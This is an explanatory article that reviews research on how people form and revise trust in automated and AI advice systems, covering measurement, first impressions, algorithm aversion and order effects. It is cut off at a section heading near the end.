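# First Impressions and Lasting Trust in Automated and AI Systems

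## What do trust, reliance and first impressions mean here, and how are they measured?

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, from autopilots and factory controllers to diagnostic software and chatbots. It goes back to the 1970s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other. Accidents made the subject urgent. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills with the opposite problem, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

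A first impression is a belief about a system that a person forms from its description, its appearance or the first few uses, before seeing much more of what it can do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this belief shapes what the person later thinks and does, and on whether it survives evidence against it. Some of the disagreement is about how people behave, but some arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

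### Trust, reliance and calibration

In an invented example, Elena, a family doctor, starts using a program that labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant. A laboratory later tells her the true answer for each mole. The program gets the first three moles right and the next five wrong.

After the third mole, Elena thinks well of the program, and that attitude is trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Elena's situation involves both, because she cannot tell in advance whether the label is right, and a patient could be harmed if it is wrong.

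Reliance is what Elena does, such as sending a patient home because the program labelled the mole benign. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In that model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. By the eighth mole, Elena may distrust the program but still follow it because the waiting room is full and she has no time to look closely. She may also trust it but leave it switched off because uploading a photograph takes longer than judging the mole herself.

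Calibration is how closely her trust or reliance matches the program's performance. If she trusts the program more than its abilities warrant, she will tend to over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong, and if she trusts it less, she will tend to under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. To be well calibrated, she would need to know the program's reliability, which is the share of cases it gets right, but she can learn little about that from three moles. A program that is right only 60% of the time will still get its first three cases right about one time in five.

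Elena also had some trust before the first photograph. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a second review titled *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 experimental studies and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, a stable trait that *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) links to age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as how hard the task is, how confident the user feels or, for a driver, the weather and the road. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, which Hoff and Bashir divide into what a person has learned before using it and what they learn while using it (*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, 2020). *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024), a paper on programming tools, includes experience with similar systems and the brand's reputation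 in this prior knowledge.

Some studies of first impressions try to change trust before use by altering the system's description, while others try to change trust during use by altering the first few outputs. There is no strong reason to expect the same result from both.

### Ratings and behaviour

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it from what they do. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add physiological measures as a third category, but most of the evidence on first impressions comes from ratings and behaviour. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 recent experiments and found that most used self-report alone (24), while two used behaviour alone. Twelve of the 33 didn't define trust. Among the rest, Lee and See's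 definition was the most cited, ahead of one from management research that treats trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. That willingness is closer to an intention than an attitude, and many questionnaires mix the two, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out.

Researchers can ask people to rate their trust once, at the end, or after every case. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment that took a rating after every case. Its 75 participants had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The participant then rated their trust by marking a line from "I don't trust it at all" to complete trust, scored from 0 to 100. Subtracting each score from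 the next gave 39 changes in trust per person. If Elena's score is 80 after the third mole and 50 after the fourth, the change is −30. A single final rating would miss this change, and it would not show whether someone who finished at 50 had risen or fallen to that score. Researchers disagree about when to take the rating, because the timing can alter how damaging an early error appears.

Behavioural measures usually need two answers from the user, one before the system's advice and one after it. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the advice had any effect, since Elena may agree with the program simply because both recognised an obvious melanoma. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates the switch rate as the number of times the user changed their answer to match the system, divided by the number of initial disagreements, which leaves out cases where the two agreed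 from the start. If Elena initially disagrees with the program on 10 of 20 moles and changes her answer to match it on 4 of them, her switch rate is 40%. Her final answers agree with the program on 14 of the 20 moles, or 70%, but she had reached ten of those answers before seeing its advice.

A switch rate of 40% can reflect good or poor reliance, depending on whether the user switches to right or wrong answers. For example, the program might be right in six of the ten disagreements. If Elena's four switches are all to correct labels, she never follows a wrong label and misses only two chances to correct herself. If they are all to wrong labels, she follows the program every time it is wrong and rejects it every time it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore reports two further figures. Over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong answers to which users switch, and under-reliance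 is the share of its right answers to which they fail to switch. Both count only cases where the user initially disagreed with the system.

Where answers are numbers, researchers use the weight on advice, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that the user travels:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If Elena first estimates the chance of malignancy at 40%, the program estimates 80%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

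The formula can give meaningless values when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 70, receives advice of 72 and ends at 76 scores 3, which makes little sense as a degree of reliance. Researchers handle this problem in different ways. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice is less than five units from the first forecast, and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1. Calculated this way, people gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. A different statistical method, applied to the rounds in which people saw only one source of advice, gave a weight of 0.55 for the personal AI. Small differences in "reliance" between papers may therefore come mostly from how it was calculated.

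Trust ratings can also be a poor guide to how much people rely on a system. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The dermatologists learned beforehand that the system was about 80% accurate. Their trust ratings, collected afterwards, explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave the advice. They mostly kept to their own opinions. In the 1,384 cases where a dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, the dermatologist ended with the right answer only 10% of the time.

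Other results vary on how closely trust ratings match behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong link and others that found a mismatch. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), people's trust scores for a robot were unrelated to how much they used its pointing gestures. Behaviour is no purer a measure, because two people can both follow a system while holding quite different opinions of it. An experiment that finds early errors lower ratings and another that finds they don't affect the switch rate may therefore both be right.

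All these measures were developed around systems that give one answer to one question. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that they fit chatbots poorly. In a long conversation there may be no first answer to compare with the last, and a user can accept a chatbot's reasoning while rejecting its conclusion. They suggest measuring how much of the system's text the user keeps in their own, and tracking whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, defend the simpler approach, at least for some products, because code editors and writing assistants still offer suggestions that the user accepts or dismisses one at a time. That seems fair for those tools, but it leaves open how well the laboratory findings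 apply to an hour-long conversation with a chatbot.

### Why order experiments show everyone the same outputs

Suppose Elena ends up with a low opinion of the program. The errors probably explain most of that, but a researcher cannot tell from her case alone whether it mattered that the successes came first. To test that, the researcher needs a second doctor who sees the same eight moles with the same eight labels in reverse order, so the errors come first. If the second doctor used a better program, any difference in trust might only mean that people notice when a program is better.

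Order experiments vary when a system's mistakes appear. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), one group saw all of an image classifier's correct outputs first and all its mistakes last, and another group saw the opposite. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) added a baseline group in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Their participants checked whether a model had correctly placed a box around a face in each of 40 blurred photographs. Everyone saw the same photographs, and the model was right on 60% of them overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the baseline group. The researchers recorded what people did with the boxes and how they rated the model. Studies with other aims try to prevent order from favouring any one result. Küper and colleagues,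 for example, shuffled the correct and incorrect advice separately for each dermatologist.

The comparison works because the order of the evidence should make no difference to an ideal learner. Biswas and colleagues take their standard from Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Under this rule, independent pieces of evidence lead to the same final belief in any order. Suppose Elena begins with no view about the program's reliability. By this standard, she should expect it to be right 80% of the time after seeing the three successes, and 40% of the time after then seeing the five errors. Her colleague, who sees the errors first, should fall to about 14% and then also reach 40% after the successes.

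If Elena and her colleague end at different percentages, the order of the cases has had an effect. If Elena ends at 55% and her colleague at 30%, each has given more weight to the early cases than to later ones of the same kind, which is a primacy effect. If Elena ends at 25% and her colleague at 55%, each has given more weight to the latest cases, which is a recency effect.

Neither is always a mistake. The ideal learner can ignore the order of cases only if the program stays the same, so a user who suspects that it has changed has good reason to give recent cases more weight. Pesenti and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions. Given that belief, discounting the first session would be sensible.

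Stickiness is the degree to which early trust or distrust persists after the system's performance has ceased to justify it. It differs from primacy in that the yardstick is the system's performance and not the weight of earlier cases against later ones. A belief can be sticky without any primacy effect, for instance if it came from an advertisement and Elena has seen no early cases at all. It can also be sticky because people learn slowly. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people feedback on an AI system's accuracy and found that their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who learns at that pace will hold on to a first impression too long even if they treat every case alike. (Mathematical models of trust also use the word "stickiness", for a number that sets how strongly a starting belief resists new evidence.)

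A change in trust is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. When Elena's expectation drops from 80% to 40% after five errors, she is learning correctly, and a user whose trust never changed would be more worrying. A lasting impression can also be accurate. Suppose the five mistakes came from a smeared camera lens that the clinic has since cleaned, and the program now gets nine moles in ten right. If Elena still trusts the program as much as she did after the third mole, she is close to the truth, and a colleague who gave up on it is under-relying. An experimenter who sets the system's reliability can tell whether a user's trust is justified, but Elena, who has seen only eight moles, may not be able to.

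## Why do people trust a machine before they have tested it?

When Elena opens her program for the first time, she has no record of its successes and failures, but she already has some sense of how far to trust its first label. Her trust depends on how the program comes across, what she believes about machines in general, what she hopes to gain and what its makers have told her. Researchers have studied all four, and many found that people trust an untested machine a fair amount. Others found the reverse, often because they had put people in a different situation.

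### ELIZA

The oldest example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in a 1966 paper. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned them into questions, much as a psychotherapist might. In the paper, which is quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In 1976 he wrote that he had not realised that "extremely short exposures" to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in quite normal people.

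Weizenbaum called this the Eliza effect. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* explains that the effect made him doubt Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer could be assumed intelligent if it held a convincing conversation in text. ELIZA's users found it convincing, although only they understood the conversation.

Weizenbaum's observations were not an experiment. He had no comparison group, and believing that a program understands you is different from believing that its advice is right. Still, they suggest one plausible source of early trust. People who talk sensibly about a subject usually know something about it, so fluent speech is a reasonable clue to a person's ability. It can be misleading when it comes from a machine. Elena's program prints only one word per mole, which gives her little of this clue, but a chatbot can explain its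 verdict in three well-written paragraphs whether or not the verdict is correct.

### The expectation that machines don't err

Elena may also expect a lot from the program simply because it is a machine. Researchers call this the perfect automation schema, the prior belief that machines make almost no errors. People who hold this belief often judge machines harshly once they fail.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) describe three studies of students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

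Explaining why the aid might err prevented this fall. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. If Elena learns that her program confuses stray hairs with ragged borders, she could calibrate her reliance better by ignoring its labels on hairy moles. But she could also conclude that its mistakes have a harmless cause and trust all its labels. The students' unwarranted trust looks more like the second response.

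The schema has two parts: high expectations and all-or-none belief, the view that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that validates a questionnaire on complacency, describes earlier work that measured the two separately. In that work, they were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after an error.

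A person's initial beliefs about a machine can make their trust collapse after one error, even without a particular bias against machines. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 90% chance that the program is flawless and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. Her colleague thinks it makes occasional mistakes and is right 95% of the time. Both therefore give it a 95% chance of getting the next mole right. It then gets one of 20 moles wrong. Her colleague expected about that many errors, but Elena can now rule out the flawless program, so she must conclude that it is broken.

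More recent experiments cast doubt on how general the schema is. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, expected to find it in a stronger form for AI, on the grounds that people would see AI as more expert than older software. Their 823 participants assigned loans, assessed simulated X-ray scans for malignant cells or estimated how reactive containers in a simulated chemical plant were. Each participant received recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half of them saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest saw only correct ones. The average trust ratings afterwards were:

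| Task | Human expert | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray scans | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human expert more than the machines every time. The type of adviser explained between about 5% and 12% of the variation in trust, depending on the task. An error reduced trust in the expert about as much as it reduced trust in the machines. In the X-ray task, participants estimated their adviser's reliability at 77% on average, when it was 90% or 100%.

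Rieger and colleagues' results are not enough to conclude that the schema has died out since 2003. They took their ratings after people had used the system, so the ratings don't measure how much trust participants had beforehand. They also described the human as a subject matter expert, unlike the human in earlier studies, and someone can think very highly of a machine and still think more highly of a specialist. The preference for the human also depended on the question. Participants favoured either machine over the human when asked who should assess their own loan application, perhaps because they expected a machine to be less biased.

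### Swift trust

People sometimes trust a stranger at once because they stand to gain from doing so. Psychologists call this swift trust, and Robert Hoffman and colleagues applied the idea to machines in 2013. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024), a review of trust in workplace automation, describes how swift trust in machines might work.

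Their account starts from three grounds for trust that Lee and See borrowed from research on human relationships. Performance is how well a machine does its job, process is whether its way of working suits the job, and purpose is what its designers made it for. Trust between people tends to begin with performance. We watch what a new colleague does, then judge how consistent they are, and only later come to trust their motives. But a machine's purpose seems clear from the start. A mole program exists to classify moles, so Elena assumes it is there to help her and her patients. According to Lucas and colleagues, workers assume this even about machines designed with no thought for workers' safety.

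People also trust a machine more when they expect to benefit from it. Many users trusted ChatGPT even though it sometimes invented citations. In their review, Lucas and colleagues suggest this may be because users had so much to gain from a tool that gave them answers they lacked.

This is a plausible explanation, but the review doesn't measure how much ChatGPT's first users trusted it, or whether those with more to gain trusted it more. If swift trust plays a part, Elena should trust the program more readily when the waiting room is full and a quick answer would save her an hour, whereas early trust that came only from her beliefs about machines should be the same every day.

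### What a description adds

A salesperson can tell Elena that the program is 95% accurate before she has photographed any moles. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how such a figure affects trust. They asked 1,994 people online to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 dates. After 20 dates, each participant saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always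 80%.

During the first 20 dates, participants had not learned whether any of the model's predictions were right. Those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answers more often than the rest. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch rates, a modest effect, and 1.4% after the feedback screen. For trust ratings, it explained 4.9% of the variation before feedback and 0.8% after, although participants gave both ratings at the end and had to remember how they had felt earlier.

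Participants who were told nothing about the model's accuracy behaved much like those who had read that it was 60% or 70% accurate. This fits poorly with the perfect automation schema, because people who assume that machines are nearly flawless should have acted more like the 95% group. Perhaps few people expect a machine to be good at predicting romance. Yin and colleagues also paid some participants ten cents for each correct final answer, and this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. Payment might have had some effect if people trust machines for what they can gain, but the sums were tiny.

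In two further experiments, Yin and colleagues changed the score on the feedback screen. Among 757 new participants, those who had read 90% still switched more than those who had read 60% if the model had got all of the first 20 dates right. If it had got only 55% right, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference. The last experiment, with 1,042 participants, compared a wider gap in stated accuracy, 50% against 90%, and the figure then made a difference even after a score of 55%. The observed score also mattered, whatever participants had read. Participants tended to trust the model more if it had beaten their own score, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

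So the effect of a description shrank when evidence arrived, but it often didn't disappear. A lasting effect is not in itself stickiness, because it can be reasonable. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time by chance alone. Someone who has read that a model scored 90% on a large data set, and then sees it score 80% on 20 cases, has good reason to keep giving the first figure some weight.

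Most descriptions of a system include more than an accuracy percentage. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kennedy and colleagues had people choose between invented models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy generally influenced their choices most. People paid less attention to whether the training data were relevant, which arguably should have mattered more than the amount of data.

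*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) looked at technical detail and reputation in a more realistic setting. The 42 participants, all students on computer science courses, did a practice job interview over Zoom. Some days later, they reviewed excerpts from it, along with scores for conciseness and anxiety and advice on how to improve. They believed an AI had produced all this, but trained researchers had done it by hand, in the same way for everyone.

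Only the introduction to the model differed between the two groups. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model from 150 interview transcripts using a decision tree, a simple kind of algorithm. The other half read that Meta had built it as a deep neural network, trained it on 63 million news articles and refined it on more than 100 interview transcripts. Each description ended with a line giving the model's complexity as "Basic" or "Advanced". Students had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

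The students who read the advanced description gave scores closer to the system's (an effect size of r = 0.42, where 0 means no difference between the groups). They had also rated some excerpts before they knew about the AI, and they later moved those ratings further towards its scores (r = 0.44). They agreed more with its written advice (r = 0.33) and were more willing to apply it in future interviews (r = 0.31). But their trust ratings were not significantly higher.

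The description may have changed students' reliance without changing their trust, but with only 21 students in each group, the evidence for this is weak.

 

A sample this small can easily miss a real difference. The rankings that Chu and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen student from the advanced group would have a higher trust rating than one from the basic group about 60% of the time, and a larger shift towards the system's scores about 76% of the time. The groups therefore differed in trust in the same direction as in behaviour, but less clearly.

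The experiment also can't show which part of the description caused the effect, because the developer, the algorithm, the training data and the summary label all changed together. Meta's name or the word "Advanced" might have been enough on its own. Most of the students were novices in AI, but they were studying computing, so the technical terms may have meant more to them than they would to Elena.

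### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. The main experiments behind these two well-known findings mostly concern different stages of a person's experience with a machine, although the names sound like opposites.

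In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied how people use advice from sources they have not tested. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. On average, participants moved 30% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to people and 45% when it was attributed to an algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The advice was accurate enough that both groups should have moved further, so the preference for the algorithm was not over-reliance.

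The effect also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, but it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment similarly kept to their own opinions.

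*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines what happens once people have seen an algorithm at work. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. One group began with 15 practice forecasts. After each one, they saw their own answer, a statistical model's answer and the student's actual result. Other groups saw only their own results or only the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast that was close enough.

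Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. In one of the two kinds of task, the humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. The researchers argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Later writers have often cited this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which Logg and colleagues call a misreading. Participants in the control groups, who had not seen the model make a forecast, chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person. The two papers' findings on untested systems therefore largely agree.

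People don't always favour an untested machine, though. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to a computer's, and in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's advice on an operation more often than a computer's. The results probably differ partly because of who the machine was compared with. This was ordinary members of the public in the weight-guessing task, a doctor in the medical study, and an expert in Rieger and colleagues' experiments.

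Seeing errors doesn't always turn people away. Logg and colleagues cite work from 1999 in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments about logic problems after they had seen it err. Dietvorst and colleagues found that experience of an imperfect model can put people off it, but their results don't show whether a mistake on the first student does more harm than one on the fifteenth, because the students were chosen at random and the order of the model's hits and misses in the practice groups was left to chance.

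## Does a good or bad start change how people judge the same system later?

The most direct way to test whether early mistakes do lasting harm is to begin with a whole run of mistakes or successes. Changing when a single mistake occurs is a weaker treatment and may not have the same effect.

### Insect experts and novices

Nourani, King and Ragan controlled the order in this way in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. The 111 participants in their analysis reviewed 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph came with a species label and a highlighted area that supposedly showed which parts of the picture an image classifier had used. There was no real classifier, and an entomologist on the team wrote the labels and drew the highlights, making 19 labels right and 21 wrong (47.5% accuracy).

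Fifty-five participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses and counted as experts in the study. The other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about insects. About half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Nobody told participants the true species, so they had to judge each label for themselves. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs, which gave eight ratings per person.

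Experts who saw the classifier's successes first trusted it at the start, then lowered their ratings as it made more errors. Experts who saw its errors first gave it low ratings at the start and only slightly higher ones by the end. Novices trusted the classifier in either order.

Participants also described in their own words how their trust had changed. Of the 28 experts who saw the successes first, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and then dropped. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 wrote that it had risen. Eleven said they didn't trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen, even though the labels had improved. One expert noticed the improvement but had already lost trust, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

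The researchers conclude that a good start gives experts a chance to build trust and adjust it later, while a bad start can leave them with a general distrust of the system.

### Was the distrust a mistake?

Some of this pattern would appear even in people with no bias. The main comparison uses each person's average over all eight ratings. Suppose an expert spots every error and simply reports the share of labels that have been right so far:

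| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% |
| Errors first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% |

These reports average 80% in one order and 17% in the other, although both end at the same figure. Average trust would therefore differ greatly between the two orders even if people tracked the system's record perfectly, so the gap doesn't show that the start had a lasting effect.

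The change between the first and last ratings is more informative. The record-keeper's rating would drop by 52.5 points after a good start and rise by 47.5 after a bad one, so the two changes should be similar in size. The real experts' ratings dropped a long way after a good start but hardly rose after a bad one, which does look like distrust that persists.

The experts who kept their distrust were arguably still well calibrated, because a classifier that is wrong more than half the time is little use to someone who can name most of the insects unaided. The final ratings don't show whether they were, because some experts gave them just after watching 21 errors in a row and others just after 19 successes. If a bad start lowers the last rating and a good finish raises it, the two effects may partly cancel out, and the size of either can't be worked out from the rating alone.

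A better test came after all 40 labels, when participants estimated the classifier's overall accuracy, a question with a known answer. Experts who had seen the successes first gave higher estimates than experts who had seen the errors first. Both groups had seen the same evidence, so this is a primacy effect. But a longer trust questionnaire at the end of the study showed no clear effect of order (p = 0.055, meaning that if order made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about once in 18 tries). So there is fairly good evidence that a bad start lowered the experts' opinion of the classifier's accuracy, but weaker evidence that it lowered their final trust.

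### Expertise and noticing errors

The researchers suggest that the novices' trust stayed steady because many of them couldn't spot the errors. For example, the classifier labeled a metalmark butterfly a brown argus, and someone who can't tell the two apart wouldn't notice the mistake. The two orders must therefore have looked much the same to many novices, and novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both. They may still react as strongly as experts to a bad start if they can see the errors.

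Studies of medical images also suggest that experience helps people catch a system's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the markings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

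Experience may only partly protect people from a system's later errors when the system has started well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every radiologist had the same good start, the experiment can't show how much of the drop it caused.

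### A system that gradually improves

Elena's program might start badly and then improve in small steps as its makers retrain it. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on gradual change that used a much simpler task. The 98 participants looked briefly at a grid of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid recommended an answer each time. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not how, and they never learned whether an answer was correct. They rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 every ten trials.

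Trust held up for a while and then fell when the aid got worse, but it also fell when the aid got better. The researchers suggest that starting at 50%, no better than chance, damaged trust so much that later success couldn't restore it. In a second experiment, 49 new people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

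Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reliable enough, and suggest a minimum of about 70%. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that trust tended to rise when a system's accuracy was above 70% and fall when it was below.

There are two reasons to doubt that the start made the difference. First, in the first block, people trusted the aid that began at 70% accuracy less than the one that began at 50%. If the 50% aid had made a terrible first impression, people should have trusted it less from the beginning. Second, the aids' later accuracy also differed. The aid that began at 70% was perfect for three blocks and right 90% of the time overall, while the one that began at 50% was perfect for only one block and right 75% overall.

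Without feedback, people had little to judge the aid by except how often it agreed with them. Suppose someone gets 75% of the grids right unaided, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. An aid that is right half the time will agree with them on 50% of grids, and a perfect aid will agree on 75%. If they trust their own answers, the perfect aid will seem wrong a quarter of the time. This could help explain why trust didn't rise, though not why it fell. The aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they felt better able to tell when the aid was wrong.

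Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the 50% and 100% starts. The main change was that participants answered before they saw the recommendation and could then revise their answer. This let the researchers calculate a switch rate, which they call dependence. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, excluding those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time.

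This time trust hardly changed in either group, and the two groups trusted the aid about equally. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about three points per block as it got worse. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant alone. Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that people's dependence on a system can change while their trust stays the same.

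People might switch their answers more often with a better aid even if they have formed no view of it. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are usually less sure of their wrong answers. An aid that guesses at random disagrees just as often when they are right. The accuracy of people's final answers also rose with the aid's reliability, but that would happen to anyone who sometimes takes its advice.

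People may have learned something even when their trust ratings stay flat. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the data behind their earlier finding that beliefs about an AI system move at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. They found that 67.3% of the beliefs people reported after feedback hadn't changed. The rest moved at almost the full rate, but that figure excludes the unchanged beliefs, so it doesn't measure how fast people learn. Someone who repeats their last answer may have the same opinion as before, or a slightly different one that they didn't bother to report. Holland and colleagues asked for a trust rating 31 times, so their participants had many chances to repeat an answer.

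Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the same kind of task and told them the correct answer after every trial, so they could check how well the aid was doing. Even with this feedback, people who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, including in later blocks when it did worse than the other group's aid. Trust didn't follow the changes in reliability in either group.

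This looks like strong evidence for a lasting first impression, because both groups saw an aid that was right 75% of the time overall and had the feedback to find that out, but the study has two problems. The researchers first measured trust after ten trials, so they can't rule out that the two groups differed before anyone had used the aid. Their analysis also appears to treat repeated ratings from one person as if they came from several people, which can make a chance difference look real. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations a test assumes, but a comparison between two groups totalling 80 people should have 78.

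People seem to learn how reliable an automated aid is when researchers ask them about it directly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting high for some students and low for others.

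Across the experiments, the estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The aid's latest answers strongly influenced the estimates, a recency effect that is the opposite of what a lasting first impression would produce. The wording of the question may matter, because asking whether the next answer will be correct calls for a forecast, while asking whether "I can trust" a system calls for a general judgment, which people may feel less need to revise after each case.

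### Three sessions in one week

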